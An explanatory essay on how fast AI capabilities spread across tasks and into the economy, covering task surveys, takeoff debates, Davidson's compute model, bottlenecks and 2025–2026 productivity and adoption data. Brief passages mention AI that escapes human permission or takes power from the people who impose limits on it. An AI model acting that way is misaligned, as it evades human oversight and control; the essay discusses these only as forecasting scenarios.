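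Economy-wide change is gradual in both cases. If AI slowly becomes more reliable at each task, firms with different accuracy requirements switch to it at different times. If AI goes suddenly from failing at a task to succeeding, the flat curve means that this happens at widely different times for tasks of the same length. At the July rate, the share of tasks of a given length that AI can do takes 10.7 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

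### How far the results extend

The survey covers only work that an AI could do in writing from a short description. GPT-4's 10% rule removed more than a third of O\*NET's tasks, and the researchers had surveyed only 58% of the rest by July 2026. Real jobs often require opening files, using several programs and asking colleagues for missing information, which the survey doesn't test. These requirements would probably lower success rates most on long tasks and make the slope steeper. The results measure capability, not adoption, which comes later because firms need time to act.

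The projections assume that the log-odds of success keep rising in a straight line. Mertens and colleagues call the projections an upper bound, because the growth in computing power that drove past progress may become too expensive. A different curve, which treats failures as accumulating over a task, gave similar projections but also assumes steady progress. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* similarly shows that four statistical models fit METR's past data equally well but give very different forecasts.

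The newest models in the survey date from August 2025, and some later evidence suggests that progress has been much faster than the survey's trend. The best reported score on GDPval rose from 47.6% in 2025 to 84.9% in April 2026. This gain of 1.8 in log-odds took about eight months, but it would take 4.4 years at the survey's July rate. GDPval has different tasks and judges, and developers may have trained their models for this kind of test, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the claim that the projections are an upper bound.

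METR's measurements of newer models fit its earlier trend better. The best 50% horizon rose twelvefold, from 59 minutes in March 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, while doubling every four months would give an eightfold increase. On only the tasks that METR keeps private, the horizon for Opus 4.6 is just over seven hours, which is close to the trend. Measuring stronger models will be harder, because none of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours.

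Repeating the survey with the same examples and newer models would be a better test. The July estimates imply that frontier models released in mid-2026 would succeed on about 78% of 90-minute tasks. If success rates on these tasks had risen as fast as they did on GDPval, the figure would be above 95%, unless disagreement between judges lowered the measured rate.

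## Spread of task difficulty against speed of AI progress

Mertens and colleagues' survey covers only part of cognitive work, which includes most office jobs and the thinking that physical jobs require. AI forecasters have argued for years about how quickly AI will take over all cognitive work, a transition they call the *takeoff*. Some expect AI to take over a few tasks at a time while people do the rest, and others expect little visible change until late, followed by a very large one.

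### Whether people fill the gaps

In a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, about six times the usual rate, so he expected AI to change the economy greatly before it reached its full power. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful. He also expected that by the time AI took over the last of people's work in a process, they would be adding little to it, so output would not jump when they left.

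In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), AI researcher Richard Ngo said that AI's impact should have few sudden thresholds because people will be "filling in the gaps" at every stage. Suppose a refund takes ten steps and an airline's AI agent can do three. If employees do the other seven, the agent is already useful, and each new model can take over another step. If people and AI could not share the job, the agent would be useless until it could do all ten steps, and the whole job would have the threshold of its hardest step.

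Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, partly agreed with Ngo but drew a different conclusion. He expects firms to add one AI skill to an industry where humans still do most of the work, take the profit and stop there. This is one reason he expects AI to have little effect on economic output until it is powerful enough to bypass the human economy.

Yudkowsky's other reason is that technology is often not what holds an industry back. In a debate with Christiano about Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he pointed out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little if approval takes most of the time. AI that could build houses would be subject to the same laws that already stop people from building them. He therefore expects the economy to grow at roughly its present pace until an AI system that no longer needs anyone's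 permission ends that growth abruptly.

This argument is about obstacles to use, so it would hold even if tasks differed widely in difficulty. Yudkowsky also argues that the last abilities could arrive together. Relatively few genetic changes separate human brains from chimpanzee brains, yet humans can build spaceships and nuclear reactors, which evolution never selected them to do. If AI developers came across something equally general, AI could pass the thresholds of very different tasks at almost the same time.

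Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make AI useful at every stage. Benchmark results so far support him on this point, since current models do useful work in some occupations but fail at most tasks in others. But these models may not have the general ability Yudkowsky has in mind, so their uneven progress is weaker evidence about what would happen once an AI system had it.

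The two positions are closer than they sound in the debate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. He also told Yudkowsky that an abrupt takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing.

Refusals of this kind let a backlog build up, as a law against automatic loan approval would among banks. The change that followed would be more abrupt if the refusals ended everywhere at once than if they ended industry by industry.

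### Tasks ordered by the computing power they need

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, turned the dispute into a calculation for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. His driver is *effective compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train the largest AI model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half as many operations, effective compute doubles. It is the product of three quantities:

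effective compute = quality of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Each task has a threshold on this scale, and Davidson weights the tasks by their economic value in 2020. His best guess is that AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks after a training run of 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms, and all of them after a run 10,000 times larger, at 10³⁶ operations.

He then estimates how fast developers would cross this gap. Once investors recognise AI's potential, he expects effective compute to grow by about 0.7 tenfold increases a year (a factor of 5), because one developer can take a rapidly growing share of the world's AI chips. When that share can't grow further, the rate falls to about 0.4 (a factor of 2.5). The average is about 0.5, so

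time = 4 / 0.5 = 8 years

Davidson divides spread by speed, as in the calculation of the 10–90 time for corn and reapers, but measures from 20% to 100%. The model's code also sets thresholds for other shares of tasks. The table lists these thresholds with two sets of dates, and the second set assumes that AI speeds up AI research.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Effective compute, compared with the 20% level | Date at a steady 0.5 tenfold increases a year | Date if AI speeds up research |
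|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/27 | 2.9 years before | 2.5 years before |
| 10% | 1/7 | 1.7 years before | 1.5 years before |
| 20% | 1 | Start | Start |
| 50% | 52 times | 3.4 years after | 2.2 years after |
| 100% | 10,000 times | 8 years after | 3.4 years after |

Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the 10,000-fold gap is weak, and he considers anything from tenfold to a hundred-millionfold plausible. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computing power to train GPT-3 as GPT-2. After trying both models, Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two improvements of that size, or about 90,000 times as much computing power.

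Data on human brain size suggest a much smaller gap. People with brains 10% larger score about 5 points higher on IQ tests on average. Davidson extrapolates this, "heroically" as he puts it, to 120 points for a brain ten times larger, which implies a gap of 10 to 100 times. But a single intelligence score leaves out the main reason to expect a wide spread, which is that AI may be far better than people at some tasks long before it can do others.

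The difficulty of sharing work between people and AI also points towards a small gap. Davidson counts a task as automatable only if firms could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making this a priority. If splitting jobs between people and AI takes a lot of reorganisation, the AI that makes partial automation worthwhile may be only slightly weaker than the AI that can do the whole job. The size of Davidson's gap therefore depends partly on whether Ngo is right that people can easily do the parts of a job that AI can't.

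### When AI speeds up AI research

The last column of the table uses a simple assumption about research. If AI does half of the tasks in AI research, researchers can concentrate on the other half and work twice as fast. If it does 80%, they can work five times as fast. In general, the speed rises from its original level g₀ to

g = g₀ / (1 − a)

where a is the share of research tasks that AI does. Suppose that this share equals the share of all cognitive tasks that AI can do, and that progress depends only on research. Going from 20% to 100% then takes 3.4 years instead of 8.

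The thresholds are spread as widely in effective compute as before, but effective compute passes them faster and faster. AI takes about as long to go from 20% to 50% of tasks as it did to go from 5% to 20%, and then goes from 53% to 100% in the final year. At a steady speed, it would never gain more than 11 percentage points in a year. A wide spread of difficulty therefore protects less against a sudden jump at the end if AI accelerates its own development.

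Davidson's full model gives less extreme results because it includes obstacles that the simple formula leaves out. Some tasks need machines rather than thought, and doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress. With his best guesses for every input, the transition takes about 12 years if AI does not help with research or raise output, and about 5 years if it does.

He then ran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen inputs. The median transition took 2.9 years, and about 80% took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median is shorter than his best guess of five years partly because he discarded runs in which AI could already have automated a noticeable part of the economy, which reduced the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. Another reason is that AI research was easier to automate than other work in many runs.

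In roughly 15% of the model's runs, the transition took less than a year, mostly because the gap was small and one developer could quickly take a much larger share of the world's chips. Davidson added about 10 percentage points for a sudden jump in ability that the model can't represent, which brought his own estimate to about one in four. His median stayed at three years, but he saw a 20% chance that the transition would take more than ten.

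### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average but grows if each produces 1.001.

In AI research, the corresponding quantity is how much better algorithms get when the total amount of research doubles. Call this r, and let K be all the research done so far. The quality of algorithms is then proportional to Kʳ. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research grows at a rate

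dK/dt = cKʳ

where c is a constant. If r is 1, every doubling of K takes equally long. If r is 1.25, each doubling takes 16% less time than the one before, so progress accelerates without more chips or people. If r is 0.8, each takes 15% longer, so progress continues but slows down.

Davidson estimated r at 1.25, and he thought such acceleration more likely than not once AI could do all the research. He called his figure for the growth of research spending shaky, and he assumed that the efficiency of algorithms for the most advanced AI doubles every 2.5 years. If it doubles every year with the same growth in research, r is above 3. Experiments need chips as well as researchers, which reduces the benefit of extra AI researchers. Jones and Tonetti give a more general reason for doubt. In their economic model, automating both production and research speeds up growth remarkably slowly, because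 the few tasks that still depend on people hold back the rest.

The calculation also describes a future in which AI does all the research. People still do much of it, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. The effect could still be substantial. In the table's simple example, AI that does 30% of research tasks makes progress 43% faster, though progress would return to its old speed if AI stopped helping.

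### The shape of the threshold distribution

Davidson's results depend on thresholds for which there is hardly any evidence, and the model's code links them in a questionable way. Suppose a forecaster raises Davidson's effective compute threshold for the hardest tasks by a factor of 1,000 but leaves the threshold for 20% of tasks unchanged. The code then makes the easiest tasks easier, lowering the threshold for 5% of tasks by a factor of 12, and AI reaches 6% of tasks about 2.5 years earlier.

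This matters because 6% is the point at which investors in the model recognise AI's potential and spend much more. Assuming that the last tasks are harder therefore brings the investment boom forward, only because of the formula. In this case, the transition takes 11 years in a revised version of the code that leaves the easy tasks unchanged, compared with about 8.6 years in the original.

The distribution also has an end, because some finite amount of computing power is enough for every cognitive task. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) orders tasks by complexity and shows that if the distribution has no end, and its tail of ever more complex tasks is thick enough, there is always enough work for people and wages may rise forever. The time to "100% of tasks" would then be meaningless, although AI could still take over a large majority of today's tasks quickly.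 New kinds of work could create such a tail, but Davidson counts only tasks that existed in 2020.

Ranking tasks by computing power alone can also put them in the wrong order, because a task may remain out of reach for lack of good training examples, however much computing power developers have. Davidson leaves out training data and acknowledges that including it could speed up or slow down the transition. If data for the remaining tasks had to come from hospitals, courts and factories one at a time, progress would be slower and the dates when AI could do those tasks would be further apart.

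The model also fixes how fast spending grows before and after investors notice AI. Epoch AI's later GATE model, which links computing power, automation and economic growth, lets investment respond to expected returns. Investors who expect AI to become able to do many tasks can spend in advance, which speeds up AI progress, but the high cost of expanding quickly limits how much they can spend early.

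### What AI could do and what firms use it for

Davidson's three-year forecast is for what AI could do, given enough chips to run it. He expected its impact to be slower, because people would be cautious and firms would need time to reorganise. He guessed that actual use could take around ten years to rise from 20% of tasks to more than 95%, provided that AI stays under human control. He expected shorter delays in AI research, where companies can use their own models without persuading customers or regulators.

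A constant delay between AI becoming able to do a job and taking it over would only shift the dates of adoption, but delays may get shorter as AI improves. Suppose AI becomes able to handle refunds in 2027, but an airline needs four years to reorganise its records and procedures first. In 2030, AI becomes able to handle complaints about lost luggage, and it can now do most of the reorganisation needed for that job itself, so the work takes only a year. AI takes over both jobs in 2031, even though it became able to do them three years apart.

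This is how slow adoption today could lead to abrupt adoption later, and Davidson makes an exception for it in his forecast. Once AI is clearly better than people at nearly everything, it might remove the remaining obstacles, either by speeding up the reorganisation or by taking power from the people who impose them. Its impact could then grow faster than its abilities. The argument depends on whether delays come mainly from work that AI can do, such as rewriting software, or from decisions that people keep for themselves, such as granting licences.

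The same distinction complicates Davidson's starting point. He judged in 2023 that AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, partly because estimates of the AI market ranged from only $10 billion to $100 billion. But sales measure how much people use AI, and if firms are slow to adopt it, sales could be small even if AI could already do far more.

### How the forecast compares with progress since 2023

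Recent tests place AI at very different points on Davidson's scale. The best DAYJOB score, about a quarter, would put AI near the start of the transition, while the best GDPval score would put it near the end. Neither score measures the share of cognitive tasks that firms could profitably hand over to AI.

The speed of progress is easier to compare. With the thresholds and steady speed in the table above, AI would take 6.2 years to go from 20% to 80% of tasks, or 3.2 years if AI sped up research. At the rate Mertens and colleagues measured for frontier models up to August 2025, success on a typical task would take 6.8 years to rise from 20% to 80%. At the rate the best GDPval score rose between 2025 and April 2026, the same rise would take about one year.

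The survey therefore fits Davidson's model without AI speeding up research, and GDPval implies a transition faster than his median. As with adoption curves, neither comparison separates the effect of the spread in task difficulty from that of the speed of AI progress. GDPval's one-year transition is also probably too short for cognitive work as a whole, since developers may have trained their models for tests like it.

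Evidence about AI use points the other way. Davidson estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy if firms used it wherever it was profitable. Yet few executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen any effect on productivity. Either AI can still do well under 20% of cognitive tasks, which is possible given DAYJOB's harder tasks, or firms are leaving large gains unused. In the second case, the kind of backlog Christiano described is already building up.

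## From adoption to output and employment

Executives who report that AI has not affected productivity may be right, even if their firms adopted it at the best time. A firm at its adoption threshold is indifferent between AI and the old method, so its gains come later, as AI improves.

### The gain at the threshold

The airline with the refund agent gains 200R − 192 dollars per task, where R is the agent's success rate. The gain is zero at the airline's threshold of 96%. If the failure rate then halves every year, the gain is $4 per task after one year, $6 after two and $7 after three, and it can never exceed $8.

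Now suppose there are many firms, and each adopter's gain is the distance by which the driver x has passed its threshold. The average gain per potential adopter is then the area under the adoption curve up to x:

G(x) = ∫ F(s) ds, which gives dG/dx = F(x) = A

As the driver rises, the total gain therefore grows at a rate equal to the share of adopters. When adoption jumps, the total gain starts growing faster but does not itself jump.

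Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, prove a similar result for a whole economy's total factor productivity (TFP), which compares output with the labour and capital used to produce it. When automation is smooth, firms hand each task to machines at the point where machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to TFP. The gains come afterwards, as productivity in that task grows at the rate of machines instead of people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity in American private business has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's since 1950. At that rate, and with constant wages and machine prices, a machine does the task for 30% less than a person would ten years after the switch.

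Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, American business would have lost 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023. That figure depends on how quickly firms automated tasks, which they estimated by asking ChatGPT to label a long list of tasks decade by decade. When they halve that rate, the machines' minimum lead shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than the reason for it.

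The refund staff lose work on the day of the switch, but the airline's costs have not fallen, so it has no reason to cut fares and there are no extra passengers to create other jobs. Labour productivity (output per hour worked) rises at once, because the airline carries the same passengers with fewer hours of work. Official productivity figures can therefore improve before firms are any better off.

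Firms can soften the change by not replacing people who leave. If 2% of the refund staff quit each month and the airline hires nobody, half of them are still there nearly three years later. This protects current employees, though the airline pays some who have little to do, and it leaves no openings for people looking for such jobs. Bunched adoption might therefore appear in hiring figures well before it appears in layoffs.

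### When output does jump

Output can jump if firms switch long after passing their thresholds. Suppose the airline needs three years to put its refund rules in order after the agent reaches a 96% success rate. By the time it switches, the agent fails on only 0.5% of tasks, so the airline immediately gains $7 a task. A thousand firms waiting for the same legal ruling could together cause a visible jump in national output.

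A sudden advance can have this effect without any delay. If a new release raises the agent's success rate from 90% to 99%, the airline passes its threshold and gains $6 a task the same day. Output also jumps when adoption tips, because each new adopter raises the gains of those that have already adopted.

A wave of barely profitable switches to AI could reduce both employment and national output for a while if the displaced employees don't find other work. Firms would be using chips, electricity and engineers for work that the idle employees could have done.

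### Tasks that hold back the rest

Even if AI does some tasks for free, the remaining tasks limit how much output can rise. An airline that rebooks passengers instantly still can't fly more of them without more pilots and aircraft. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another, as the percentage change in the ratio of their quantities when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is below 1, no quantity of one task can make up for the absence of another.

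Suppose σ = 0.5 and all tasks are equally important. Output Y then depends on the quantity Yᵢ of each task:

1/Y = average of 1/Yᵢ

If AI supplies a share a of the tasks in unlimited quantity, their terms in the average fall to zero. If workers on the other tasks carry on as before, output is multiplied by

1 / (1 − a)

The output multiple is 1.25 when AI does 20% of tasks, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. Going from 80% to 90% doubles output, while the first ten points raise it by only 11%. With σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the multiples at 20%, 50% and 90% are only 1.10, 1.35 and 2.7.

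Output rises more if the displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. With σ = 0.5, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − a)², or 4 when AI does half of the tasks.

These formulas assume that AI is free, but at the adoption threshold it costs as much as the people it replaces. The table adds this cost to the formulas. Each year AI takes on another tenth of all tasks, σ is 0.5, and displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. On each task, AI initially costs as much as human labour, measured in hours of work, and then gets cheaper.

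| Year | Share of tasks AI does | Output if AI's cost falls 26% a year | Output if AI's cost falls tenfold a year | Output if AI is free from the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 8 | 80% | 2.3 | 12 | 25 |
| 9 | 90% | 2.8 | 29 | 100 |

Adoption rises at the same steady pace in every column, but output rises slowly at first and then steeply. When AI's cost falls by 26% a year, output grows by 1.4% in the first year and 26% in the ninth. Slow growth after AI has taken over a few tasks is therefore weak evidence that growth will stay slow.

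*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments about very fast growth, points out that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. It concludes that if full automation is possible, it is hard to construct a scenario without explosive growth. The effect could be spread out if some tasks need far more computing power than others, the kind of gap Davidson tried to estimate.

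Bottlenecks also make losses larger than gains. With σ = 0.5, doubling the output of a tenth of tasks raises total output by about 5%, while halving it lowers total output by about 9%. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring forward its dangers, because an attacker needs to damage only one link, such as the financial system.

### How much growth economists expect

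Jones and Tonetti use the bottleneck formula to show how little a very capable AI might add. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so with σ = 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. If cognitive tasks account for a third of GDP and AI did them all for free, GDP would rise by less than a fifth with σ = 0.3, rise by half with σ = 0.5, and more than triple with σ = 0.75.

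One argument that σ is low comes from computers. Computing power has become vastly cheaper and more plentiful, yet the share of business income spent on it fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably spend a growing share of their income on it. But a value estimated from past machines may be too low for AI. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on its growth model, acknowledges that its single, constant measure of how AI and human labour combine is quite simplified, and that the real pattern is likely to change over time. Firms might, for example, redesign a process so that the tasks AI can't do are no longer necessary.

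The calculation for cognitive tasks also holds everyone else's work constant. If all the displaced office workers took other jobs and were as productive as the people already doing them, the workforce in those jobs would roughly double, and the gain with σ = 0.3 would be nearly 50%. Retraining that many people would take years, so part of the gain would come long after AI could do the office work.

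In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend if AI continues the historical pattern of American business. If every machine improves as fast as those in the computer industry did, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower case, results are almost the same for 75 years whether 3% of tasks can never be automated or all of them eventually can, so early growth figures can't be used to tell which is true.

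*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to these bottlenecks, which economists regard as serious constraints. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post on Jones and Tonetti's work, cites growth of 13% by 2040 in their fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come sooner.

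Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, reaches a much smaller figure by a different route. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the gain in productivity from small improvements is

share of tasks affected × average saving on those tasks

If AI saves 14% of the cost of tasks that make up 5% of the economy, total factor productivity rises by 0.7%. A 2024 draft of the paper estimated the gain at no more than 0.71% over ten years, or 0.07% a year, and at less than 0.55% after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn.

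Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) also calls a rise of 0.71 percentage points plausible. The dispute is therefore largely about how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each. Acemoglu's inputs come from existing studies, so they are a reasonable guide to a period in which AI changes little, but they would not reflect an advance that took AI past many thresholds at once.

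### Investment in steps

Economists have long asked whether total investment is smooth when individual firms invest in bursts. *Explaining Investment Dynamics in U.S. Manufacturing* cites data on 12,000 large American factories between 1972 and 1988. More than half expanded their capital by close to 50% in a single year, and a single project accounted for 25% to 40% of the average factory's investment over the 17 years. When total investment rose, the main reason was that more factories were making their big investments, not that each investment was larger.

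*Menu Costs and the Neutrality of Money* (Caplin and Spulber, 1987) shows how such steps can cancel out across firms. In its model, firms pay a fixed cost to change a price, so each waits until inflation has eroded its real price to a lower limit, then raises it by a fixed amount to an upper limit. If firms' real prices are evenly spread between the two limits and the money supply grows without jumps, the average price rises exactly in line with the money supply.

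The same arithmetic applies to firms that replace their AI systems. Suppose each firm upgrades when the best system is 10 points better than its own, and firms' gaps from the best system are evenly spread between 0 and 10 points. When the best system improves by one point, 10% of firms upgrade by 10 points each, so the average system in use also improves by one point.

Adoption is no longer smooth when progress comes in jumps. If the best system improves by 5 points overnight, half of the firms upgrade on the same day to the same system. Even if progress is smooth after that, those firms upgrade together again after another 10 points. Caplin and Spulber note that firms that differ slightly in when they act would drift apart over time, so the bunching could fade.

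First-time adoption has no history of earlier adjustments to spread firms out. Caplin and Spulber criticise models in which every firm reacts to a change in the same way, because that reasoning strictly applies only to the first shock to an economy that has always been in equilibrium. The arrival of capable AI agents may be much closer to such a first shock than the next upgrade will be. If so, any smoothing has to come from differences in firms' thresholds and delays.

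*Heterogeneity and Output Fluctuations in a Dynamic Menu-Cost Economy* (1991) extends their result to firms that differ in their costs and in the shocks they face. Whether the economy has only one possible outcome depends on both how spread out firms are and how strongly their choices reinforce each other, much as in the condition for tipping.

### How prices and wages smooth the total

Caballero and Engel's model of factory investment, in which a backlog of delayed projects can set off a burst of investment, forecasts better than standard models. But it assumes that firms can buy as much labour and capital as they want without driving up their prices.

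Khan and Thomas (2008) removed that assumption in *Idiosyncratic Shocks and the Role of Nonconvexities in Plant and Aggregate Investment*. In their model, factories' steps substantially affect total investment if wages and interest rates stay fixed, but the effects become too small to matter when they respond. If many firms want to invest at once, borrowing and hiring become more expensive, so some firms wait. In an earlier version, Thomas and Khan (2004) found that lasting differences in productivity between factories weaken the bunching even before prices react.

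Both results could hold for AI, depending on how much of the economy adopts at once. If only airlines want refund agents, their demand hardly affects AI prices or wages, so they can switch as abruptly as Caballero and Engel's model allows. If most of the economy wants agents in the same year, prices should react. Suppose a release is equivalent to a 39% price cut, and developers respond to the surge in demand by charging 28% more. If thresholds are uncorrelated and have a spread of σ = 1, the release then moves at most 10% of potential adopters past their thresholds, instead of at most 20%.

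Falling wages would also slow adoption. If displaced refund staff accept lower pay elsewhere, employers there have less reason to automate. Employment then falls more gradually, but workers earn less.

Higher prices may do little to slow the most profitable uses of AI. In Patwardhan and colleagues' study, GPT-5 cost 76 cents and saved $54 per task, so its price could rise about 70-fold before the saving disappeared. A shortage of computing capacity would end low-value uses long before it affected these.

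Limited computing capacity can still delay the total effect. If serving every firm for which AI is worthwhile took ten times the present capacity, and capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the last firm would have to wait two and a half years even if every firm wanted to switch today. An agent that works for hours needs far more computing than an assistant that gives a single answer, so the shortage could get worse as firms move to agents.

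### Reorganisation before the gains

Firms often have to spend time and money on reorganisation before a new technology becomes profitable. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*, because measured productivity dips before it rises. Statisticians count the hours that employees spend cleaning up records and redesigning procedures, but they mostly don't count the result as output. Later, the reorganised firm produces more, and the statistics show the gain but not the investment that made it possible.

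Suppose a firm assigns 5% of its staff to this work for two years, which lowers its measured output by 5%, and then produces 10% more than it did at the start. If all firms start together, national output falls by 5%, stays there for two years, then rises by nearly 16% when they finish. If a tenth of firms start each year, output never falls by more than 1%, and after the third year it grows by about one percentage point a year. The J-curve delays the gains in both cases, but they arrive gradually only if firms start at different times.

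The time firms need to reorganise around AI could explain why so few executives report any effect from it. But a firm that bought AI subscriptions and changed nothing else would report no effect either. To show whether gains are coming, surveys would need to ask how much firms are spending on reorganisation.

### Productivity and jobs in 2025 and 2026

American productivity has grown faster since the pandemic, but the timing does not clearly point to AI. According to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), labour productivity outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The 0.7-point difference matches Aghion and Bunel's estimate of AI's effect, but the faster period began three years before ChatGPT. Growth has also slowed while more firms have adopted AI. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna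 związana z płacami* (2026) reports growth of 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, and the rate was 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

Quarterly figures look more dramatic than year-over-year ones. US productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, the fastest in two years, but by only 1.9% over the preceding year, according to The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) also revises its figures after publication. It raised its estimate of growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%.

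Productivity gains are largest where AI use is common. Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival*, published in October 2025, cites a Goldman Sachs analysis that found the pickup concentrated in technology and related fields such as scientific research, engineering and consulting. Goldman thought it was too early to credit AI with all of the increase. These industries had also invested for years in cloud computing and other software, so the concentration alone doesn't show how much of the pickup came from AI.

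Hiring in the United States appears to have slowed without a wave of layoffs. The economy added 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2.0 million in 2024. This is what one would expect if firms were using AI to do the work of people who leave. But economists cited by The Business Times say that trade and immigration policy has reduced both the demand for workers and their supply. Firms may also be hiring less because they are unsure how many staff they will need as they invest in AI, which would affect jobs before AI had replaced anyone. In September 2026, hires were stable at 5.4 million and layoffs at 1.6 million, and job openings had risen to 7.5 million.

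Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating more tasks lowers labour's share, while improving the machines on tasks already automated raises it. The decline is consistent with rapid automation, but most of it came before firms used generative AI widely. In their figures, capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023.

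An abrupt gain in output would probably show up quickly in national statistics. If AI raised output per hour by 3% within one quarter, the annualized growth rate for that quarter would be about 12 percentage points higher, far more than the usual revisions. An effect the size of Acemoglu's estimate, 0.07% a year, would be too small to see. The sudden loss of a small occupation would also be invisible, because 100,000 workers is less than 2% of the people American employers hire in a month.

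## Measured AI adoption, 2023 to 2026

In late 2025, a US Census Bureau survey found that 18% of American firms used AI, while the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives found that 78% did. The surveys differ in their questions, their respondents, and how they count firms, so these percentages are a poor guide to how far adoption has gone. However, a series that repeats the same question can show whether adoption rises gradually or in jumps.

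### Firms in the Census Bureau's survey

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples 1.2 million businesses in rotation, contacting a sixth of them every two weeks. From September 2023, it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes at the start and about 10% by late 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) finds that the share rose 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, about twice as much as in the survey's first year.

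Since November 2025, the Bureau has asked a broader question about AI use in any business function, which raised the measured adoption rate to about 18%. The change added 10.6 points in professional services, about a third of the new rate there, and 7.5 points in manufacturing, about three-fifths of the new rate there. Most manufacturers that use AI therefore probably use it in their offices rather than in production.

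Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Bureau's figures, lists every result since the change. Its table averages six surveys at a time because six surveys cover the whole sample once.

| Twelve weeks ending | All firms | Gain | Health care and social assistance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | | 20.7% | |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 points | 20.9% | 0.2 points |
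| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 points | 22.8% | 1.8 points |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 points | 25.0% | 2.3 points |

Adoption sped up during 2026, both overall and in health care, but a few months of data can mislead. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo made a chart from the Bureau's figures in which adoption by large firms appeared to be falling. In the version Willison redrew a year later, the rate for firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

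The Bureau changed its question again on 19 October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The new question includes a note that this was "formerly referred to as" AI. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so adoption probably did not fall. In the next survey, 25.0% said yes.

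### What workers, executives and payments show

The Real-Time Population Survey, run by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, asks American workers aged 18 to 64 whether they use generative AI for their job. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) lists the results by quarter. The share who did fell from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 31.0% in the fourth, then rose by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points every quarter, reaching 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. With 5,000 to 6,000 respondents, the margin of error on a single reading is more than a percentage point, so the differences between these gains mean little.

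Among other surveys of workers, Gallup also finds rising AI use at work, while Hartley and colleagues report a decrease, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026).

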